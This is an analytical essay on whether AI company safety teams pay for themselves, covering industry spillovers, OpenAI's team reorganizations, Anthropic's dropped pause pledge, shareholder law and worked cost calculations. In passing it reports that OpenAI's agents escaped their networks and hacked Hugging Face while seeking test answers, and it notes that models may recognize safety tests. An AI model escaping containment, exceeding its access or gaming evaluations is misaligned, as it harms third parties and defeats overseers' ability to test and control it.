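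American nuclear plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other," a phrase that became the title of a book about them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, does research and spreads good practices. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how it once brought about the firing of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Plant owners also formed an insurance company that covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

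If a major accident at one AI company would also hurt its rivals, a safety team's spillovers can be worth a lot to the company that pays for them. Suppose each of four companies would lose $50 billion in value after a major accident at any of them, and a $100 million research project would cut the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points at each company that uses the results. If the company that pays for the project keeps the results secret, it avoids an expected loss of $50 million and is $50 million worse off. If it publishes them and all four companies use them, it avoids an expected loss of $200 million and is $100 million better off. The project is profitable only because rivals use the research, which would usually hurt the company that paid for it.

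But each company saves the same $200 million if one of the others pays. A company that expects a rival to do the research should therefore wait, and all four may end up waiting. INPO solved this problem by making the whole industry contribute, backed by a federal regulator that could take away a plant's license. AI companies have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety practices, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

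The nuclear industry's history suggests that shared liability may not lead companies to oversee one another's safety until after a serious accident. From 1975, US law made every plant operator share the cost of a large accident at any other operator's plant, which gave the owners a financial reason to watch one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

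## What AI companies have chosen, and by what measure

AI companies know more than outsiders about what their safety teams cost and bring in, so their decisions are evidence about both. If a company spends $300 million a year on a team that no law requires, its leaders presumably expect a benefit worth at least that much to them. But that benefit could be profit, a safer world or less criticism, and outsiders can't tell which from the spending alone. The leaders can also be wrong. For example, a company short of chips might close a team that would have paid for itself within three years.

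Reorganizations are even harder to interpret, because closing a team doesn't always end its work. A company that dismisses 25 researchers has decided that their work isn't worth their pay, but one that moves them to other teams still pays them and may only have decided that they would be more useful there. Since it dissolved its Superalignment team, OpenAI has mostly moved people to other teams.

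### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and the rest of society prepare for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI moved his staff to other teams and put its new chief economist in charge of the economists. Brundage said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish.

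OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team a month earlier to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. By February 2026 it had closed this team too. It moved the seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist," according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He resigned that July.

These two closures fit the idea that companies first cut the work that benefits them least. But OpenAI probably didn't close the teams to save money, since seven people at $1 million each would cost $7 million a year and OpenAI kept paying them. Neither team's main job was testing models, so the closures are also weak evidence of how much OpenAI values its tests.

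The July 2026 merger did affect the people who test models. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who works under the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Chen told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner.

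In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents had used unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

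OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior people handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

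According to Constantin, OpenAI called the change streamlining before a share sale. A critic could infer that OpenAI doesn't expect investors to pay for a separate safety team. But OpenAI also replaced much of its business leadership that summer. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left in the same week, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). The safety departures may partly reflect this wider shake-up.

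OpenAI's behavior after the merger is better evidence. In late September it held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). So safety tests could still stop a release. This one case can't show whether a more independent team would have stopped other releases.

### Whether safety staff should work apart

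Several safety experts told The Information in 2024 that OpenAI might have made a mistake by separating its Superalignment team from its other researchers, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can also find problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may not see the model until shortly before launch. Meyer reports that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch.

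OpenAI had not incorporated its own research on emotional reliance into its launch tests when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, which is another argument for integrating safety work with model development. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the 2026 changes in similar terms, saying they would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to Calcalist.

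The main objection is that the company loses an independent check. People who report to the head of research may hesitate to delay a model that he wants to release. Constantin also points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. The leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement each estimate a 3% chance in their own area, so all three approve the model. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 9%, which is above the company's limit, and it should have held the model back.

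At OpenAI, Jain could add up the three estimates, so the company may still have this check if she gets them in time and can stop a launch that Glaese and Chen support.

Separate safety teams also make mistakes. In August, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. The Preparedness team still existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even by the *Financial Times*' account.

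Google DeepMind has combined the two approaches, so its central team can focus on new problems while product engineers run established tests. Meta took a different approach in 2021, but the proposal to centralize its social researchers also included tighter control over access to their work, so a central team isn't necessarily more independent.

Spreading safety staff through a company also makes it harder to tell whether they are worth their cost. If 1,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on safety tests, the company pays for the equivalent of 50 full-time testers, but no budget shows it.

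### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. It had hoped that clear test results would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

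The old policy might also have required safeguards that were impossible to achieve. The research organization RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says reaching it is "currently not possible." Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy calls this a collective action problem. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," according to Futurism. Semafor reports that the chief executives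 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
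- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safety measures.

Thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which a close competitor is less careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. It did choose to delay a training run in November 2026. Thezvi's other main complaint is that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong enough, and that a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself the argument is.

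Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they were critical of the new policy at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Since the policy's second version, an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent protection. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

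They also suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would cost far less than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could check it more easily than an argument about whether a model is safe.

Anthropic says it built its third level of safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. This and the dropped pledge suggest that the company will pay for safety staff and classifiers but won't promise to fall behind its competitors. Its motive is unclear, because a company interested only in profit would have dropped the pledge, and so would one that believed a pause would help careless rivals.

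Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if it had a clear lead. A company that wanted only profit would use the lead to win customers, while one that meant what Anthropic has promised would give up part of it to work on safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, the leading team can do this and still win.

### Paying outsiders instead

A company can also pay for safety research without employing the researchers. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. Meyer reports that he hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might make him less independent or appear to. He had left partly because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype, and they might have dismissed his too if OpenAI was still paying him.

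Outside research also lets companies share costs. In the earlier example, a company that paid for the $10 million deception test alone lost money. If the five companies that benefit each give an outside laboratory $2 million to develop the test, each saves $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million. They need an agreement, though, or each may wait for the others to pay.

Outsiders can't replace a company's whole safety team. They can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and its employees still have to turn the findings into safeguards for its products. The new state laws also leave large developers responsible for assessing their own risks. Outside funding works best for general research that doesn't depend on a particular company's models. Companies also find it hardest to capture the benefits of that kind of research.

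### Whether a loss to shareholders is a mistake

The remaining premise, the fifth, is that a choice is a mistake for the company if it lowers the company's value. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of this view in 1970, in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ordinary ethical customs. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interests require is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the money, without being elected to do so. He thought owners who care about pollution could give their own money to reduce it.

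Friedman didn't object to good works that pay for themselves. For example, a company might improve the town where it operates to attract better employees. His only complaint was that people called this social responsibility. He wouldn't have objected to a safety team that makes money.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree that companies should serve their shareholders but point out that shareholders care about more than money. Friedman's advice works well if shareholders can do as much good with their dividends as the company can by giving up profit, but often they can't. Their example is a store that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if the store stops selling the magazines than if they donate the profits to gun control.

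Suppose a safety team costs $300 million a year, brings the company $240 million and is worth $1 billion to everyone else. The shareholders lose $60 million, so the team is a mistake by Friedman's standard. But the net benefit to the company and everyone else combined is $940 million.

For Hart and Zingales, the answer depends on what else the shareholders could do with the $60 million. The safety team produces about $17 of benefit to others for each dollar the shareholders give up. Shareholders who care about those others should want the company to close the team and let them fund an outside laboratory if the laboratory could produce $20 of benefit per dollar, but to keep the team if the laboratory could produce only $5. Shareholders who care only about money would close the team in either case.

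Friedman's argument is therefore strongest against general alignment research, which a university might do just as well. It is much weaker against testing an unreleased model, because donating to a university would not give it access to the model.

Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on choices like these. Keeping the team would cost a person who owns a millionth of the company $60 a year, so even someone who cares only a little about strangers might vote to keep it. But the majority would be spending the money of shareholders who voted no, so part of Friedman's objection still applies.

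### What the law allows

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have less freedom to say they are giving up profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against directors of the classified-ads company Craigslist who had tried to protect their open policy of not maximizing the company's value to shareholders. But courts rarely second-guess directors who say a decision serves the company in the long run, so an ordinary company can defend most safety teams by citing legal, reputational or regulatory risks.

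Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more explicit freedom to weigh interests other than shareholders'. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something that no sensible businessperson would approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

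Under these rules, directors can probably keep the team that loses $60 million a year, or close it if they consider the matter properly and decide the money would do more good elsewhere. People the company's model might harm have no right to sue under this law to keep the team open.

Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI," according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its seven founders have warned investors that their decisions may go against investors' expectations. A single share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so other shareholders can't overrule them.

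Friedman's complaint is weaker here, because investors knew when they bought shares that the founders might put other goals ahead of profit, and they could offer a lower price. Friedman accepted that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its manager should then aim to provide the service rather than make a profit. Anthropic is somewhere between such a hospital and an ordinary company.

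The founders' power could also hurt safety, because shareholders can't stop them from cutting the safety team to get ahead of competitors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of Anthropic's board, but thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* compares the company's stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil," which didn't keep Google from paying a record penalty in a privacy case.

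OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Delaware's attorney general allowed the change on terms that require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. On paper, OpenAI's directors could not reject a safeguard because it would lower the share price.

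A Harvard paper described in Fortune is skeptical of such guardians. Its author argues that the board members who fired Sam Altman in 2023 hurt investors and the cause they meant to protect, because Altman came back while they and many safety researchers left. He thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained than that board was. But blocking a single launch is much less drastic than firing a chief executive, and employees have less reason to revolt over it. The committee would still need OpenAI's own safety staff to tell it which launches to block.

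## When a safety team is a net loss: conditions and a worked calculation

A safety team is a net loss if everything the company gains from it is worth less than everything it costs:

G + R + M + A < W + K + D + X

Each letter stands for an amount of money per year, compared with what would happen if the company had no such team.

| Term | What it covers | How well the company can measure it |
|---|---|---|
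| G, product gains | Extra profit from models that work better, minus profit lost to the team's restrictions | Fairly well, by selling versions with and without a change |
| R, reputation | Customers who stay, cheaper hiring, a higher share price | Poorly |
| M, market access | Profit the company would lose if regulators shut it out | The profit well, the chance of losing it poorly |
| A, avoided losses | The fall in the chance of an accident or lawsuit, times what it would cost the company | The cost roughly, the chance hardly at all |
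| W, pay | Salaries and shares for the team | Very well, except for what the same people could earn the company in other jobs |
| K, computing power | Chips the team uses | Well, unless chips are scarce and other uses are worth more than the rent |
| D, delay | Profit missed because models launch later | The length well, the missed profit roughly |
| X, exposure and dissent | Damages that the team's findings add to, public resignations, staff who leave to compete | Hardly at all |

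The left side is the share of the team's benefit that the company captures, broken down by source. Most terms on the right are easier to measure than most on the left, so an accountant who counts only what is measurable will usually find that the team loses money. Anthropic has called its own returns unclear, but it also told investors that it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, as Wang and Soni report.

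A company can also make the team look more profitable than it is by counting a gain twice. If a bank would leave after an accident, the lost business belongs in R or in A, but not in both. A should include only losses that the team can prevent. Suppose an accident at any of four equally risky companies would hurt all four. A team that halves its own company's risk then removes only an eighth of the total risk.

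### The break-even case

The figures in the next two parts are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A company spends $400 million a year on its safety team, $250 million on pay and $150 million on computing power. A major accident would cost the company $20 billion. If the team brings nothing else, it breaks even when

(p₀ − p₁) × $20 billion = $400 million,

where p₀ is the yearly chance of the accident without the team and p₁ is the chance with it. The team has to lower the chance by two percentage points, for example from 5% to 3%. If the chance was only 1.5% to begin with, even a perfect team would save just $300 million a year and lose money.

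The company can't observe a change of two points directly, because counting enough accidents would take decades. It has to rely on tests, which models may recognize as tests.

Smaller and more frequent losses are easier to estimate. Anthropic told investors that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If doing so costs $500 million and a safety team lowers the yearly chance from 30% to 10%, the team saves an average of $100 million a year, a quarter of its budget. The calculations below exclude this saving.

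Now suppose the team delays a launch by two weeks. The company sells $1 billion of AI services a week. As in the earlier example of a six-week delay, the new model will raise sales by 20%, and the company keeps 40% of the extra sales as profit. Each week of delay costs $80 million in profit, for a total of $160 million. But the team's work makes the company's models more reliable, which raises sales by 1% and adds $208 million in profit over the year.

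| Case | Cost still to cover | Required cut in the yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Team alone | $400 million | 2.0 points |
| With one launch two weeks late | $560 million | 2.8 points |
| With the late launch and 1% more sales | $352 million | 1.8 points |
| With four launches each two weeks late and 1% more sales | $832 million | 4.2 points |
| The same, if each delay also pushes back every later launch | $1,792 million | 9.0 points |

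With one late launch, the product gain determines the result because it lasts all year, while the delay lasts two weeks. A 2.7% rise in sales would cover the cost of the team and the delay even if the team never prevented an accident. With four late launches, delay costs more than salaries and computing power combined. In the last row, the fourth model arrives eight weeks late. Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier, so a company like it should care a lot about how many launches its safety team delays and whether staff can work on the next model in the meantime.

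The cost of a delay also depends on which profit margin the company uses. Thezvi gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11%. At that margin, the two-week delay would cost $44 million instead of $160 million. But $44 million is too low, because an operating margin subtracts research and other expenses that the company pays whether or not the model is late.

It is less clear how quickly customers leave. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, which was slow by its standards, and thezvi thinks this was partly because rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's. He also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and a possible summer lull. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on standard tests loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. If PitchBook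 is right, companies that have built their software around one model may wait two weeks for its next version rather than switch.

### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies each consider employing a safety team. Each company keeps 40% of its extra sales, and each team delays one launch by two weeks if the company listens to it. The amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Term | Business leader | Follower | Consumer platform that acts on findings | Consumer platform that ignores them |
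|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product gains | 416 | 10 | −62 | 0 |
| Reputation | 104 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Market access | 32 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Avoided losses | 200 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Pay | −250 | −60 | −100 | −100 |
| Computing power | −150 | −20 | −50 | −50 |
| Delay | −80 | −16 | −48 | 0 |
| Exposure and dissent | −40 | −4 | −50 | −200 |
| **Result** | **+232** | **−75** | **+220** | **−320** |

The leader sells $1 billion a week, mostly to large businesses that give its agents expensive work. These businesses value reliability, so the safety team's research raises sales by 2%. One client accounts for a tenth of sales and would be five percentage points more likely to leave without the team. Such dependence on one client is realistic, since The New Republic reports that two clients provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The team also lowers the chance of a 20-week ban in Europe by two percentage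 points and the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. Half the customers wait for the late model, which halves the cost of the delay.

The leader gains $232 million, and the product gain decides it. Without better products, the same team would lose $184 million.

The cost of computing power could reverse this result. The earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety computing was $1.4 billion a year, more than nine times what the invented leader spends. At that level, the leader would lose about $1 billion unless the extra chips raised sales by roughly another 2% and cut the chance of the accident by another three percentage points. One of Anthropic's computing agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A twentieth of that capacity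 costs more in a month than the invented leader's safety team spends on chips in a year.

The follower sells $100 million a week. It already has 20 engineers who copy published safety methods and run the tests the law requires, so the table shows only what a research team would add. The team would raise sales by half a percent and lower the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. The follower is worth $5 billion and can't lose more than that, however much damage its model does. It would lose $75 million a year by employing the team.

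If the leading companies stopped publishing, the follower's own team would have to supply what its engineers now copy from them. If that work were worth another 1% of sales and cut the chance of the accident by another percentage point, the team's gains would rise from $25 million to about $96 million, almost enough to cover its $100 million cost. A follower therefore has less reason to employ safety researchers when other companies' safety teams do more for the field.

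The consumer platform has sales of $300 million a week to people who chat for fun. Without a safety team, it has a 10% yearly chance of losing lawsuits worth $10 billion. If it follows the team's advice and makes its chatbot less flattering, sales fall by 1% and the chance of losing the lawsuits falls to 5%, but the team's documents raise the damages by 10% if it loses. If it ignores the advice, the chance stays at 10% and the documents raise the damages by 20%.

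The same research is worth $540 million more a year to the platform if it acts on the findings than if it ignores them. But if making the chatbot safer cost more than about 4.5% of sales, the platform would have been better off never employing the team. Once it has the findings, ignoring them is so expensive that it should still act on them unless doing so costs almost 10% of sales.

### What makes a team a net loss, and what would reverse it

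**Rivals can copy the results for free.** Tsoy considers a newcomer that offers an established provider's customers an equally safe model. The newcomer has to recover its training costs from the first customer that switches, while the established provider spreads the same costs over all its customers. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, the established provider still makes a profit if it has more than two customers. But if the newcomer could copy the safety training for free, then by the same formula the established provider could charge only what it costs to run the model and would lose everything it had spent on safety.

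A company can avoid a net loss by working on problems specific to its own models, charging for its methods, or sharing the cost with rivals. It can also publish late. Waiting six months gives it a temporary advantage but delays the safety benefit to the field by the same amount.

**Buyers can't see the difference.** *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when some AI systems are bad. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or give it to one of ten AI systems. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when few were bad and too much when many were. When participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad ones. This helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it helped less when bad systems dominated.

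A company with a good safety team should therefore want trustworthy test results published for every company. But the accuracy scores did not make people use AI more often, which suggests that a safer company would mostly win customers from less safe ones. Even participants who saw all the information gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Accuracy is also easier to show than a low risk of catastrophe, so these results probably overstate how much disclosure would help a safety team.

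**Someone else bears the harm.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Stronger liability can reverse this, but two models differ on when. In Tsoy's model, moving part of an existing liability from customers to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider raises its fees to match. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, moving losses from clients to companies corrects the companies' underspending on security.

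The models differ because customers in Tsoy's model know how safe the product is and can bargain over it, while clients in the Bank of Canada's model can't observe what companies spend. A new liability rule should therefore help a safety team most when customers can't judge safety themselves. In the Bank of Canada's model, a legal minimum for security spending works equally well. Tsoy adds that introducing liability where there was none can backfire if training can't prevent most of the accidents, because it makes the business less profitable and so reduces the incentive to invest in it.

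**Rivals are close behind.** In a close race, a delay that would only annoy a dominant company's customers can send them to a competitor. In Gan's main example, a lab with two rivals needs an 8.3% cut in danger to make a month of delay worthwhile. With one rival it needs 5%, and with three it needs 10.6%. The required cut for a lab with two rivals falls to 1.7% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, because Gan then assumes weaker competition to explain why labs race as fast as they do.

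More safety research may not be enough to end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger rises in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety knowledge, racing can persist even when that knowledge advances almost as fast as AI does. A lab would lose less by delaying if it had a long lead or if all labs faced a common speed limit. The same would be true if all labs immediately published their capability research, since nobody could then get ahead. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

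**The company makes promises it won't keep.** A promise can become too expensive as a company grows. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. If a pause costs 1% of a company's value, it would have cost Anthropic $40 million then and more than $10 billion in November 2026. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment, which would be an easier promise to keep as long as the amount didn't grow with the company's value.

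A company can meet one of these conditions and still gain from its team. The hypothetical leader could publish everything and remain ahead if its clients valued the reliability enough. The follower meets three conditions at once, because it can copy other companies' work, can't lose more than $5 billion, and gains little from reputation.

### The Gordon and Loeb ceiling

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect information, such as a list of customers, from attackers. The company chooses its spending, z, to maximize

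[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, S(z, v) is that chance after it spends z more, and L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for S. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra spending, which is v × L. A simple member of one family is

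S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1),

where α measures how well spending works. Suppose an AI company faces a 5% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, so the expected loss is $1 billion, and $250 million of safety work would halve the chance. The best amount is then exactly $250 million, or 25% of the expected loss. That is the most this formula ever recommends. If safety work were much more effective, the company could remove most of the risk for less money. If it were much less effective, it wouldn't be worth paying for.

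The ceiling assumes that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. It also assumes that the company makes a single decision, which leaves out rivals who get ahead in the meantime. The company is assumed to care only about the average result, so a certain loss of $10 million is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Finally, the ceiling assumes that the company faces one kind of threat and already has some security staff and equipment, so even a little extra spending helps.

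Even when these assumptions hold, it can be worth spending more than the ceiling. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives formulas that meet Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which it is worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition about how smoothly the risk falls raises this to almost 100%. For example, suppose $900 million of spending would remove all of a $1 billion expected loss, and each dollar helped about as much as the last. Every dollar would prevent about $1.11 of loss, so the company should spend the full $900 million.

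The 37% ceiling is still a reasonable first guess for everyday chatbot errors, because Tsoy's formula for how training reduces those errors has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. The ceiling applies only to spending to avoid losses, so a team that also improves the product can be worth more.

The ceiling doesn't apply to catastrophes, which Gordon and Loeb exclude. People will usually pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy fire insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. A catastrophe also hurts people outside the company. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, and 37% of that is $37 billion. A company that can lose only $1 trillion would calculate a ceiling of $3.7 billion. Even the larger figure could be far too low if the harm is irreversible. And nobody knows whether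 the chance is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the result at 10% is 100 times the result at 0.1%.

### Cutting a team and abolishing it

The same example shows how large a team can get before the company would be better off without one. The table assumes the $20 billion accident, the 5% starting chance and no benefits besides avoided losses.

| Yearly spending | Chance of the accident | Expected loss avoided | Gain compared with no team |
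|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| $250 million | 2.5% | $500 million | $250 million |
| $400 million | 1.9% | $615 million | $215 million |
| $750 million | 1.25% | $750 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | 1% | $800 million | −$200 million |

A $400 million team is above the 37% ceiling, which is $368 million here, but the company should cut it to $250 million rather than close it. The same is true of the $1 billion team, even though it is a net loss. Closing that team would improve the company's result by $200 million, while cutting it to $250 million would improve the result by $450 million.

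This changes if the team has large fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb point out that with high enough fixed costs, the company should spend nothing. Suppose the team needs $300 million a year for secure computers, testing software and senior staff before it can prevent any losses. If the company then spends another $250 million on safety work, it avoids $500 million in losses at a cost of $550 million and is $50 million worse off. Cutting the $250 million to $50 million increases the net loss to $183 million, because the company avoids only $167 million in losses and still pays $350 million. It should close the team or find a way to share the fixed costs. Free tools such as Petri help companies share these costs, and they help small companies most.

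Before closing the team, the company should also consider whether it will need one later. Suppose the team loses $50 million a year now but would become profitable once models are more dangerous, and rebuilding it would cost $200 million in recruitment and lost time. Ignoring interest, the company should keep the team if it expects that change within four years.
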